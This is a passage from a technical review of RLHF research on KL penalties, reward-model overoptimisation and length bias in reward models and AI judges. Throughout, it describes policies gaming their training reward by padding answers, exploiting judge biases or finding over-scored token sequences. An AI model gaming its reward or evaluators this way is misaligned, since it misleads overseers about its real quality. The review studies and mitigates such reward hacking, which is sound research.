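where a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, which moves the peak outwards. If a is 1, for example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. A better reward model can therefore support much more training before quality declines.

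Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In one set, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. With a larger coefficient, the gold score levelled off sooner, at a value the unpenalised run also reached at the same distance. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the extra proxy points were probably reward-model error. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping and warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

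Even in the runs without a KL penalty, PPO limited how far each update could move from a recent policy, which also slowed the drift away from the SFT model. Gao and colleagues do not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation (a falling gold score as the proxy score rises) than an explicit penalty did.

Even if early stopping and a KL penalty lead to the same answers, early stopping requires someone to notice when quality has peaked, whereas a penalised run can settle by itself. But β determines how far from the reference model the run settles, and quality may peak at a different distance.

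### Why length and quality can shrink together

A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how a KL penalty could act like early stopping. Suppose that reward, length and true quality follow a joint bell curve among the SFT model's answers to a prompt. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). Under the bell curve, this raises the averages by

length: cov(length, reward)/β

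quality: cov(quality, reward)/β

where cov is the covariance among the SFT model's answers. Tripling β divides both gains by three, so the quality gained per extra token stays the same. A KL penalty changes how far the policy travels, while a length penalty changes its direction.

The formula also applies when the reward favours short answers. The covariance with length is then negative, and a higher β limits how much answers shrink. Li and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty and its solutions became much shorter, but they did not train one with the penalty for comparison.

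The calculation differs from real training in two ways. Its bell curve cannot hold for a very small β, because answers have a maximum length. It also assumes that reward and quality are related in the same way for all answers, so it cannot produce the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. They attribute most of that fall to answers unlike the reward model's training data, and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep favouring length beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

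Singhal and colleagues' RLCD run with β = 0.12 also suggests that β does more than determine how far the policy moves along a single path. The run's answers were almost the same length as normal PPO's but worse, whereas a single path would predict similar quality. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one run.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee good outcomes when the reward is wrong. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

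e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0,

which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. In the proof, the policy makes extremely high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x². Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand adds at least about one point to the average reward and about 0.006 nats of divergence. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million also adds at least about one point, but only about 0.00001 nats. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.006 nats could raise the average by at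 most 0.11 points.

If the heavy tail comes from the errors and true value has a light tail, the reward can grow without limit as the divergence approaches zero, while true value ends up no higher than the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Policies with this property exist, but training won't necessarily find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together.

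Their positive result has stricter conditions. If the error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty is safe in the long run, because the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty's coefficient β approaches zero. Gao and colleagues derive a related result for independent, normally distributed error, under which the gold score should never fall as the proxy score rises. It did fall in their experiment, so the errors must have violated at least one of those conditions.

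Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Heavy-tailed errors therefore do not seem to be the usual reason RLHF goes wrong.

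Neither theorem covers length bias. A cap on answer length limits the error that a steady preference for length can cause, so this error has no heavy tail and the negative result does not apply. But the error is not independent of quality, since longer answers are sometimes better, so the positive result does not apply either. Kwa and colleagues add that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. Reward clipping and GR³'s sigmoid both bound the reward, whatever the value of β.

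### How much divergence the preference data support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the useful amount of divergence to the amount of preference data. They model true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that has learned from M comparisons and may move at most K nats can then gain no more than

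σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond the point where K equals the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise the limit on true reward and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

For WebGPT's 19,600 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is about 10.6 nats, and a smaller p would lower it. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats. To test the form of the law, Aouad and colleagues labelled up to 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A formula based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward.

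Those experiments chose the best of several answers or reweighted a fixed set of them, and did not use PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more divergence than choosing the best answer does for the same improvement. Picking the best of 1,000 answers uses only about 5.9 nats. A limit of 10.6 nats is therefore no guide to setting β in PPO. The law supports limiting divergence, but an engineer can do that just as well by stopping training early.

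### Training without a fixed reference

If a KL penalty only slows training, other ways of slowing it should work as well. Çağatan and Akgün tested something close to this by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO, an algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well with a KL penalty, all three models soon overoptimised, whatever the size of the bonus.

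A learning rate ten times lower made training stable for the smallest and largest models. The smallest improved about as much without an entropy bonus, so slower training was enough for that model. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, every version overoptimised and failed to beat the SFT model at learning rates of 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, while KL-penalised training remained effective at 10⁻⁶. This favours the view that the KL penalty protects quality, but most settings had only one run, and it is odd that the middle-sized model was the least stable.

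He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, varied the reference more gradually. Their objective penalises divergence from both the starting model π₀ and the latest policy π_t:

expected advantage − β · [w · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − w) · KL(π ‖ π_t)].

The weight w determines how much the starting model counts. If training settles, the policy and π_t become the same and the second penalty disappears, leaving only a penalty of wβ on divergence from the starting model. With β = 0.05 and w = 0.1, the long-run coefficient is only 0.005, although each update is still restrained as if the coefficient were 0.05.

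He and colleagues turned this objective into a regression method that makes sampled answers more likely in proportion to a weight. They trained it on a helpfulness task with rewards from a language model. As they lowered w at β = 0.05, measured performance and answer length rose. At w = 0, where nothing kept the policy close to its starting point, answers became unnecessarily long and 8% never produced the token that ends an answer. Restraining each update did not prevent this, because many small changes could add up. Stopping sooner might have prevented it, but they did not compare the runs at equal distance from the starting point.

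A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model worked well when Qwen2-7B-Instruct was trained with a reward model based on human preferences. Average answer length on the chat benchmark MT-Bench rose only from 1,340 to 1,358, compared with 1,559 for GRPO. The score rose from 8.33 to 8.54, compared with 8.43 for GRPO. In a separate test, PPO with both penalties beat standard PPO 59% of the time without clipping and 60% with it. These gains suggest that a strong, fixed penalty can exclude good answers that a model would reach with a weaker penalty and careful updates.

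### Reference resets and gradient regularisation

Another way to let the policy move further from the original reference model is to replace the reference with the current policy at intervals. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. The first stage multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), and the second multiplies it by the same factor again. The combined factor is exp(2 · reward/β), the same as for a single stage with coefficient β/2. After i stages, the effective coefficient is β/i.

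Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that training does not follow the theory. They trained summarisers with GRPO and measured how often an independent gold reward model scored their summaries above the reference summaries. Resets raised this rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B (82.0% with resets, 82.5% without). For the Pythia model, no fixed β matched the gold score achieved with resets.

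They explain the gains by the shape of the reward around the policy. At a sharp peak, a small change in the answers causes a large change in reward. If real quality changes more smoothly, such a peak is probably an error in the reward model. After each reset, the reward rose quickly. The gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers only once the reward had levelled off. Longer training may also explain some of the gains, since resets need many more gradient steps.

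Ackermann and colleagues then targeted sharp peaks directly with gradient regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the squared magnitude of the reward's gradient from the objective. This favours policies in flatter regions and needs no reference model. They compared it with other options on two tasks using Qwen2.5 models. One was following general instructions, with answers scored by a learned reward model. The other was solving GSM8K maths problems, with results checked by either a rule or a small language model. The figures are win rates for instructions and accuracies for maths, in per cent.

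| Task and reward | Model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| Maths, rule | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
| Maths, rule | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |
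| Maths, language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| Maths, language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

The KL penalty helped when the policy could exploit the reward, and lowered accuracy or made little difference when a rule checked the answers. We would expect this pattern if the penalty protects quality. We can learn little about early stopping from the collapse to 1.9% in the table. But in the smaller unregularised model with the same judge, accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping sooner would have avoided much of the damage.

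The instruction results are better evidence because Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early, based on the win rate during training. The KL penalty still added 4 to 9 points over the unregularised policies, which had also benefited from early stopping. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because each of the other methods had a tunable strength and the unregularised run did not. The same language model also supplied the preference labels and judged the results, and answer lengths were not held equal.

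Gradient regularisation did best in every row, which weakens the case for KL penalties even if they do protect quality. But it may not solve length exploitation, because a reward that rises steadily with length is a slope rather than a sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour flat regions where the reward is wrong.

### Equal reward and divergence, different answers

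Many papers judge a method by its frontier, the highest reward it reaches at each level of KL divergence. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give a reason to doubt that this captures quality. Their method, KLQ, builds the KL penalty into its estimate of how valuable each possible next token is. It sets

value of token = β · ln(π/π_ref) + value of the text so far,

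and trains the policy by fitting this expression to the rewards that follow. PPO instead subtracts the penalty from the reward and estimates advantages separately.

Brown and colleagues used KLQ and PPO to train 1-billion-parameter models on summarisation and dialogue with a range of KL coefficients. The two methods achieved similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, with differences that looked mostly like noise. However, GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, chose KLQ's answers more often at every coefficient on both tasks. If this result holds, two policies can match in reward and divergence while one writes better answers, and Gao and colleagues' rule that quality depends only on divergence does not extend across algorithms. The test used 32 prompts per task, so individual win rates are very uncertain. The judge may also have been responding to length, unless the answers were equally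 long.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined length and divergence together in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Win rates followed the same curve in d that Gao and colleagues had found. Correcting for length changed the frontier but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Policies with a small KL budget relied more strongly on simple features such as length. A tight penalty may therefore still allow the easiest improvement, writing more, while excluding improvements that require larger changes to the policy. This would help explain why raising β did not redirect PPO towards other qualities in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

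### Why equal values of β can differ in effect

Some of the disagreement may arise because β does not mean the same thing in every experiment. No program can add up the divergence over all possible answers, so it estimates the divergence from the answers that the policy wrote. Let r be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The three common estimators are

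k1 = −ln r, k2 = ½(ln r)², k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

The third estimator, k3, has the same average as k1 but varies less and is never negative. Classical PPO subtracts k1 from the reward, while GRPO puts k3 in the training loss and differentiates it.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that KL estimators with the same average can push the policy in different directions. When k1 is in the loss, its gradient averages zero because probabilities always sum to one, so increases for some answers exactly offset decreases for others. The penalty then adds noise without restraining the policy, whatever the value of β.

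In the earlier example with two possible answers, the SFT model gives the long answer with probability 0.2. Each answer counts as a single token. The table shows how strongly each version pulls the policy back towards the short answer when β = 1, measured as the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the long answer.

| Estimator and placement | Policy writes long answer 50% of the time | 80% | 99% |
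|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| k1 in the reward (classical PPO) | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.05 | −0.16 | −0.73 |

A negative number means the penalty pushes the policy further from the SFT model. With k3 in the reward, this happens once the long answer is common enough. The rare short answers then receive a larger penalty than the long ones, so training makes them even rarer.

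The gradient from GRPO's version of the KL penalty points in the right direction. When the policy writes the long answer 99% of the time, this gradient is on average about 13 times as large as the exact penalty's. But most of that average comes from the rare short answers. A group of 16 answers has an 85% chance of containing no short ones, and the gradient is then close to zero. When a short answer does appear, the gradient is very large.

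Experiments by Shah and colleagues are consistent with the analysis. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. Runs with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β, and several with k1 in the loss became unstable. Runs with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss were stable. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task.

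With both stable versions of the KL penalty, a smaller β gave higher accuracy. This is expected when a check decides whether answers are correct, because the policy has fewer reward errors to exploit. But some runs that trained on answers from much older versions of the policy were unstable without a KL penalty, and adding either stable version of the penalty steadied them. Better results with a KL penalty therefore do not always mean that it protected the policy from a faulty reward.

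Two other papers favour k2 in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that k2 gives the correct gradient on average when the answers come from the current policy. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that do not write text strictly from left to right, reports stable training with k2 but severe instability and gradient spikes with k3. Shah and colleagues found k3 in the loss stable, probably because they applied it to single tokens. Over a whole answer, the token ratios multiply, so if the policy gives each of 200 tokens about 5% less probability than the reference does, r is about 22,000.

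The effect of β also depends on the choice of reference model. After five stages with reference resets, a β of 0.05 has the same theoretical optimum as a β of 0.01 with a fixed reference. Token averaging and reward scaling change the effect of β too, so measured KL divergence is a better basis for comparing experiments that use the same algorithm.

### A comparison at equal length and distance

The two views make different predictions about penalised and unpenalised policies with the same KL divergence from the SFT model and the same average answer length. To test them, researchers would train some policies with no KL penalty and others with several values of β, keeping the algorithm, reward model and data the same. They would save each policy at regular intervals, measure its divergence with the same estimator, and compare saved policies from the two groups that match in divergence and average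 length.

The judge would have to be independent of the reward model and of whatever labelled its training data. Human raters would suit open-ended requests. With 1,000 prompts, chance can move a win rate by about 3 points either way, so the test could detect an advantage as large as the ones Ackermann and colleagues report. The test would also need several runs per setting.

If penalised and unpenalised policies were equally good, early stopping could replace the penalty. If the penalised ones were better, the penalty would be protecting quality in a way that early stopping cannot. Penalised policies might also write consistently shorter or longer answers than unpenalised ones at the same divergence, leaving too few matching pairs. That difference would count against the idea that both follow a single path, and researchers would then have to compare answers of similar length to the same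 prompt.

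## Is the lost quality real?

Many of the losses described so far are lower scores from a reward model or fewer wins with an AI judge. Both can fall when an answer becomes shorter without becoming less useful. If a policy's answers shrink from 230 tokens to 130, the missing text may have been an explanation that the reader needed, or repetition that only improved the results with the judge.

### Three measures that can disagree

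The reward-model score is the number training maximises. Judged preference is how often a person or a language model picks one answer over another. Task accuracy is the share of answers that pass a check of their content, such as whether a solution reaches the right result.

The same run can do badly on one measure and acceptably on another. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, reward scaling cut normal PPO's reward gain by almost half, with no detectable loss in judged preference. Of reward, judged preference and task accuracy, a drop in accuracy is the hardest to explain away. DLER's tight limit lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, and a grading bias towards long answers could not have caused the drop, because the grade depends only on the final answer.

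If the reward rises with length, we should expect shorter answers to score lower. Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 points per token. Cutting an answer from 230 tokens to 130 then lowers its score by 0.5 points, even if the cut removes only repetition. Normal PPO gained just 0.70 points in total on WebGPT. For *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer the same questions briefly, normally and in detail, and scored the answers with ten common reward models. On all ten, the brief answers had the lowest average score and the detailed ones the highest. The newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* did not follow this pattern on maths, so researchers need to check how their own reward model treats length before they dismiss a lower score.

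### How far AI judges favour length

Recent judges still rank longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question ranked by the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. In six-turn conversations, they ranked 3.00 places higher. But longer medical answers may also be better, so these figures do not measure bias alone.

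*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length bias from a legitimate preference for completeness. Expansion pairs set an answer against a longer version that elaborates without adding facts. Truncation pairs set a full answer against the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that only counted words would choose the longer text in both, while a judge of content would choose it only in the truncation pairs. Three judges favoured the expanded versions, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. They also picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of truncation pairs. These judges can detect missing content, but they also reward padding.

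A judge's bias towards longer answers matters most when two answers are about equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken answers rated as ties and found that every AI judge it tested preferred the longer one. This bias hardly changed the ranking of whole systems, because ties made up only about 20% of the data. Two policies that start from the same SFT model and differ only in their length control probably produce many more near-ties, so the bias could decide the comparison between them.

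On a test set from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long-form answers, GPT-4o acting as a judge disagreed with the human choice 419 times. In 248 of those cases (59%), it chose a long answer over the concise one that people had preferred.

### A length reward that cost 11 and 18 points

An experiment on written instructions shows most clearly how hard it is to tell whether an answer is useful or merely favoured. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) collected 351,000 procedures from web pages, such as how to make glazed nuts in a slow cooker, and kept 7,000 of them as a benchmark. The model receives the goal, a list of resources and the required number of steps, then writes the instructions. An 8-billion-parameter judge model passes them only if it finds no critical failure, meaning a mistake or omission that would stop the reader from reaching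 the goal. On 200 examples, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80.5% of the time.

Chang and colleagues then trained models with GRPO to pass this judge. The reward also included a check on the format of the steps and a term for length. If r is the answer's length divided by that of the reference procedure, the length term is 1 when r is between 0.8 and 1.2, and otherwise

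exp(−5 · (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8).

| Model | Training | Benchmark score | Average tokens | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 30.29 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | With length reward | 43.52 | 98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | Without length reward | 54.41 | 130 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 38.52 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | With length reward | 48.62 | 97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without length reward | 67.00 | 149 | 1.53 |

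The smaller model improved 55% as much with the length reward as without it, and the larger model 35% as much. The length reward was strict, falling to about 0.42 at 1.34 times the reference length and about 0.13 at 1.53 times. To break even, answers of those lengths would need to raise their chance of passing by 58 and 87 percentage points, respectively.

Chang and colleagues regard the higher scores as verbosity exploitation, and they have some evidence. In early experiments, rewording a procedure at greater length, while trying not to add information, could raise its score. They also fitted a regression to the answers of seven models, controlling for topic, number of steps and number of resources. Each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference multiplied the odds of passing by 1.015. If that figure is applied to the trained models, in a rough calculation that is not from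 the paper, 33 more points of length would raise the smaller model's score from 43.52% to 55.7%, and 53 more points would raise the larger model's from 48.62% to 67.6%. The actual scores were 54.41% and 67.00%, so the association with length is strong enough to account for the whole difference.

However, the regression cannot distinguish padding from useful detail. A missing time, quantity or temperature can count as a critical failure, and including these details makes a recipe longer. One recipe for the glazed nuts failed because it left out cooking times and did not explain when to keep the lid on. A version with those details would be longer, but it would be more likely to pass and would work better in a kitchen. The prompt fixed the number of steps, so most of the extra words probably went inside the steps, where such details belong.

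The judge is also inconsistent about vagueness. It passed one set of laboratory instructions that included the phrase "appropriate cycling conditions" and failed another that included a program "optimized for whole plasmid amplification", although neither gave a temperature. A policy trained against this judge could learn which phrases sound specific enough to pass.

The scores without the length reward come from the same judge that supplied the training reward. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored answers from the policies with the length reward. Their scores showed gains of 8 to 9 points, compared with 10 to 13 from the original judge, so most of that improvement was not peculiar to one judge. Chang and colleagues report no such check for the runs without the length reward, which they label preliminary. The extra 11 and 18 points could therefore reflect useful detail, exploitation of the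 judge or, most plausibly, some of each.

### Length-controlled win rates

If researchers cannot make answers equally long, they can try to remove the effect of length from the verdicts afterwards. The best-known method belongs to AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this regression to the verdicts:

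P(model wins) = sigmoid(m + φ · tanh(d/s) + instruction term).

Here m is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length on one instruction, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how much length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length have little more effect than large ones. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and average the predicted probabilities.

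Suppose a model's answers are 400 characters longer than the baseline's on half the instructions and the same length on the rest. It wins 72% of the comparisons in the first half and 55% in the second, so its raw win rate is 63.5%. If the instructions are otherwise alike, s is 200 characters, m is 0.2 and φ is about 0.77. Setting the length difference d to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%.

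The correction makes the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could plausibly explain that increase (p = 0.07).

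The method fails when a model's answers are almost always longer than the baseline's. If the model in the example wrote about 400 extra characters on every instruction and won 72% of the time, the length term would hardly vary. The data would then determine only the sum of the strength and length terms, about 0.94. A strong model that gains nothing from length would fit as well as a mediocre one that gains a lot. Dubois and colleagues shrink φ slightly to stop people exploiting the correction by cutting off poor answers. In an ambiguous case, this attributes wins to the model's strength rather than its length, so the correction is likely to be too small.

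*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) attributes this to a violation of the positivity assumption in causal inference, which here requires every model to give both long and short answers. The paper reports a suspected violation in one of its own models, whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters. The model's length-controlled win rate looked too high compared with its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. That score was 41.5 before training and 43.9 after.

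A second limit is that the regression removes the effect of anything correlated with length, including information. It also doesn't correct for other features that may impress a judge, such as lists, unless researchers add terms for them. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, for instance in Chang and colleagues' general test suite, but its baseline is a GPT-4 model from November 2023 whose answers average 2,049 characters. The benchmark is least reliable for policies that write much longer answers.

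### GIFT and the longer answers that scored higher

GIFT (Wang, 2025), a training method without a KL coefficient, produced such a policy. It samples several answers to each prompt, standardises both their rewards and their log-ratios ln(π/π_ref) within the group, and trains the policy to make the two match. The optimal policy of ordinary RLHF matches them perfectly at any β, so GIFT has the same family of optimal policies, but its β results from training instead of being set in advance.

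Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with a Skywork reward model and divided the reward by the square root of the answer's length to offset the reward model's length bias. The table compares the results with GRPO's. Arena-Hard's style control adjusts for formatting as well as length.

| Model and training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
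| 7B, before training | 29.1 | 30.8 | 1,989 | 2.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 38.3 | 35.3 | 2,203 | 3.2 |
| 7B, GIFT | 72.4 | 48.8 | 4,291 | 3.0 |
| 32B, before training | 35.8 | 43.5 | 1,754 | 4.4 |
| 32B, GRPO | 60.8 | 53.1 | 2,369 | 7.7 |
| 32B, GIFT | 78.5 | 61.4 | 3,327 | 15.3 |

Wang gives the lengths in tokens, but they are almost certainly in characters. AlpacaEval lists its baseline's average length as 2,049, and Hu and colleagues counted 364 words in the same model's answers, which is too few for 2,049 tokens.

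For the 7-billion-parameter model, length control cut GIFT's lead over GRPO from 34 points to 13. Even those 13 points are doubtful, because GIFT's answers were on average twice as long as the baseline's and few of them can have been shorter. GIFT also had no lead on Arena-Hard. The evidence for better quality is stronger with the larger model. GIFT's answers there were longer than the baseline's by a smaller margin, and it kept an 8-point lead after length control and doubled GRPO's score on Arena-Hard.

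Task accuracy supports a modest real gain at both sizes. GIFT scored higher than GRPO on all seven other benchmarks, by about 2 points on average, though Wang warns that several of these gaps are within the noise of a single run. GIFT's longer answers therefore seem to have been somewhat better, but by much less than the raw win rates suggest. The policies may also have ended at different distances from the starting model, and a GRPO run with a weaker KL penalty might have narrowed the gap.

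### Human judgements at matched length

Human raters avoid the particular biases of AI judges, but their comparisons still need to be controlled for length. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* already used a regression like AlpacaEval's in 2020. The regression predicted people's choices from which policies had written the two summaries and from the logarithm of the summaries' length ratio. Setting that logarithm to zero, which represents equal lengths, lowered the largest model's win rate from about 70% to 65%. The paper also compared summaries at each length separately, and the RLHF model beat the supervised one at every length.

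The same project shows why adjusting for length can remove real quality. Raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Using an article's first three sentences as the summary scored 6.23 on average, while the reference summaries, which were about a third shorter, scored 5.54. Adjusting for length lowered the first score to 5.68, removing about 80% of the lead. But raters had liked the longer text partly because it covered more of the article, and readers may want that coverage.

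The value of extra text also depended on how long the summary already was. For the largest RLHF model, whose news summaries averaged 175 characters, another 100 characters was associated with a rise of 0.87 points. For the reference summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the rise was only 0.14. If this holds more widely, cutting a short answer should do far more damage than cutting a long one by the same amount.

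*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applied the same kind of regression to human ratings of summaries and dialogue, and cautions that the result depends on how accurately the regression models the effect of length on preference. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) instead corrected for length in the instructions, which had raters choose the summary that made better use of its length. Length then had no significant effect on quality. This approach avoids statistical assumptions, but asks raters to ignore something that may strongly affect their impression.

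Matching answers directly by length is more convincing. In the ODIN experiment, students compared policies with about the same average length. Hu and colleagues matched individual answers instead. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five 200-word bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each test answer with a reference from its own band. Twenty-five people who work with language models rated the answers. The table shows win rates in per cent. Its "enhanced" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

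| Answers | People, usual reference | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched reference | GPT-4, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, brief | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3-70B, brief | 5.7 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, brief | 9.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

When references were matched for length, GPT-4's verdicts came within about a point of the human ones, which suggests that an AI judge is much more reliable once length is equal. Matching also raised the win rate of GPT-4's brief answers from 10.8% to 29.6%, so some of their original loss came from competing with longer text. But this is still far below 50%, even though GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the references. Either the request for brevity removed useful content, or the matching was too coarse. References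 in the shortest length band averaged 146 words, while some brief answers may have had only a few dozen.

Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled rate because it differs from human preference by up to 24 points. This is partly unfair, since the rate is meant to differ from human preference when the answers are of unequal length. Compared with human judgements of answers of similar length, the rate is off by 2 to 10 points for GPT-4's answers. But it is still 18 points too high for Llama's short answers and 22 points too high for Qwen's, so it can seriously understate how much quality a short answer has lost.

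They also used matched references to test models trained by direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4 as the judge. The training had made answers 39% to 45% longer. With matched references, the models kept 68% to 84% of their gain in win rate, and larger models kept a larger share.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of length controls should test several settings of each method, as Weng and colleagues did, because one policy shows only one point on the quality–length trade-off. Chang and colleagues' experiment has two points per model, one at the reference length and one at 1.34 or 1.53 times that length. Runs with targets of 1.2 and 1.4 times the reference length would show whether the score levels off once answers include the necessary details or keeps rising with length.

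The answers being compared should match in length on each prompt, within narrow bands, because two policies with the same average length may differ in where they write long answers, one where length helps and the other where it does not. Each setting also needs several training runs, because the standard error from sampling test examples does not include variation between runs. That error is only about 0.6 points with 7,000 test examples and about 1.8 points with AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

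Finally, the comparison needs a measure of task success that extra words cannot inflate. Checking the final result works for maths and code. For open-ended answers, graders can start with a list of required facts, but they must also count false statements. The disputed *How2Everything* scores could be tested directly. Editors could shorten the long procedures without removing any time, quantity or condition, and judges that played no part in training could score both versions. Similar scores would mean that the gain came from the details, while lower scores for the shortened versions would mean that other judges also reward the wording. A smaller trial in which people follow the instructions would show which versions work.
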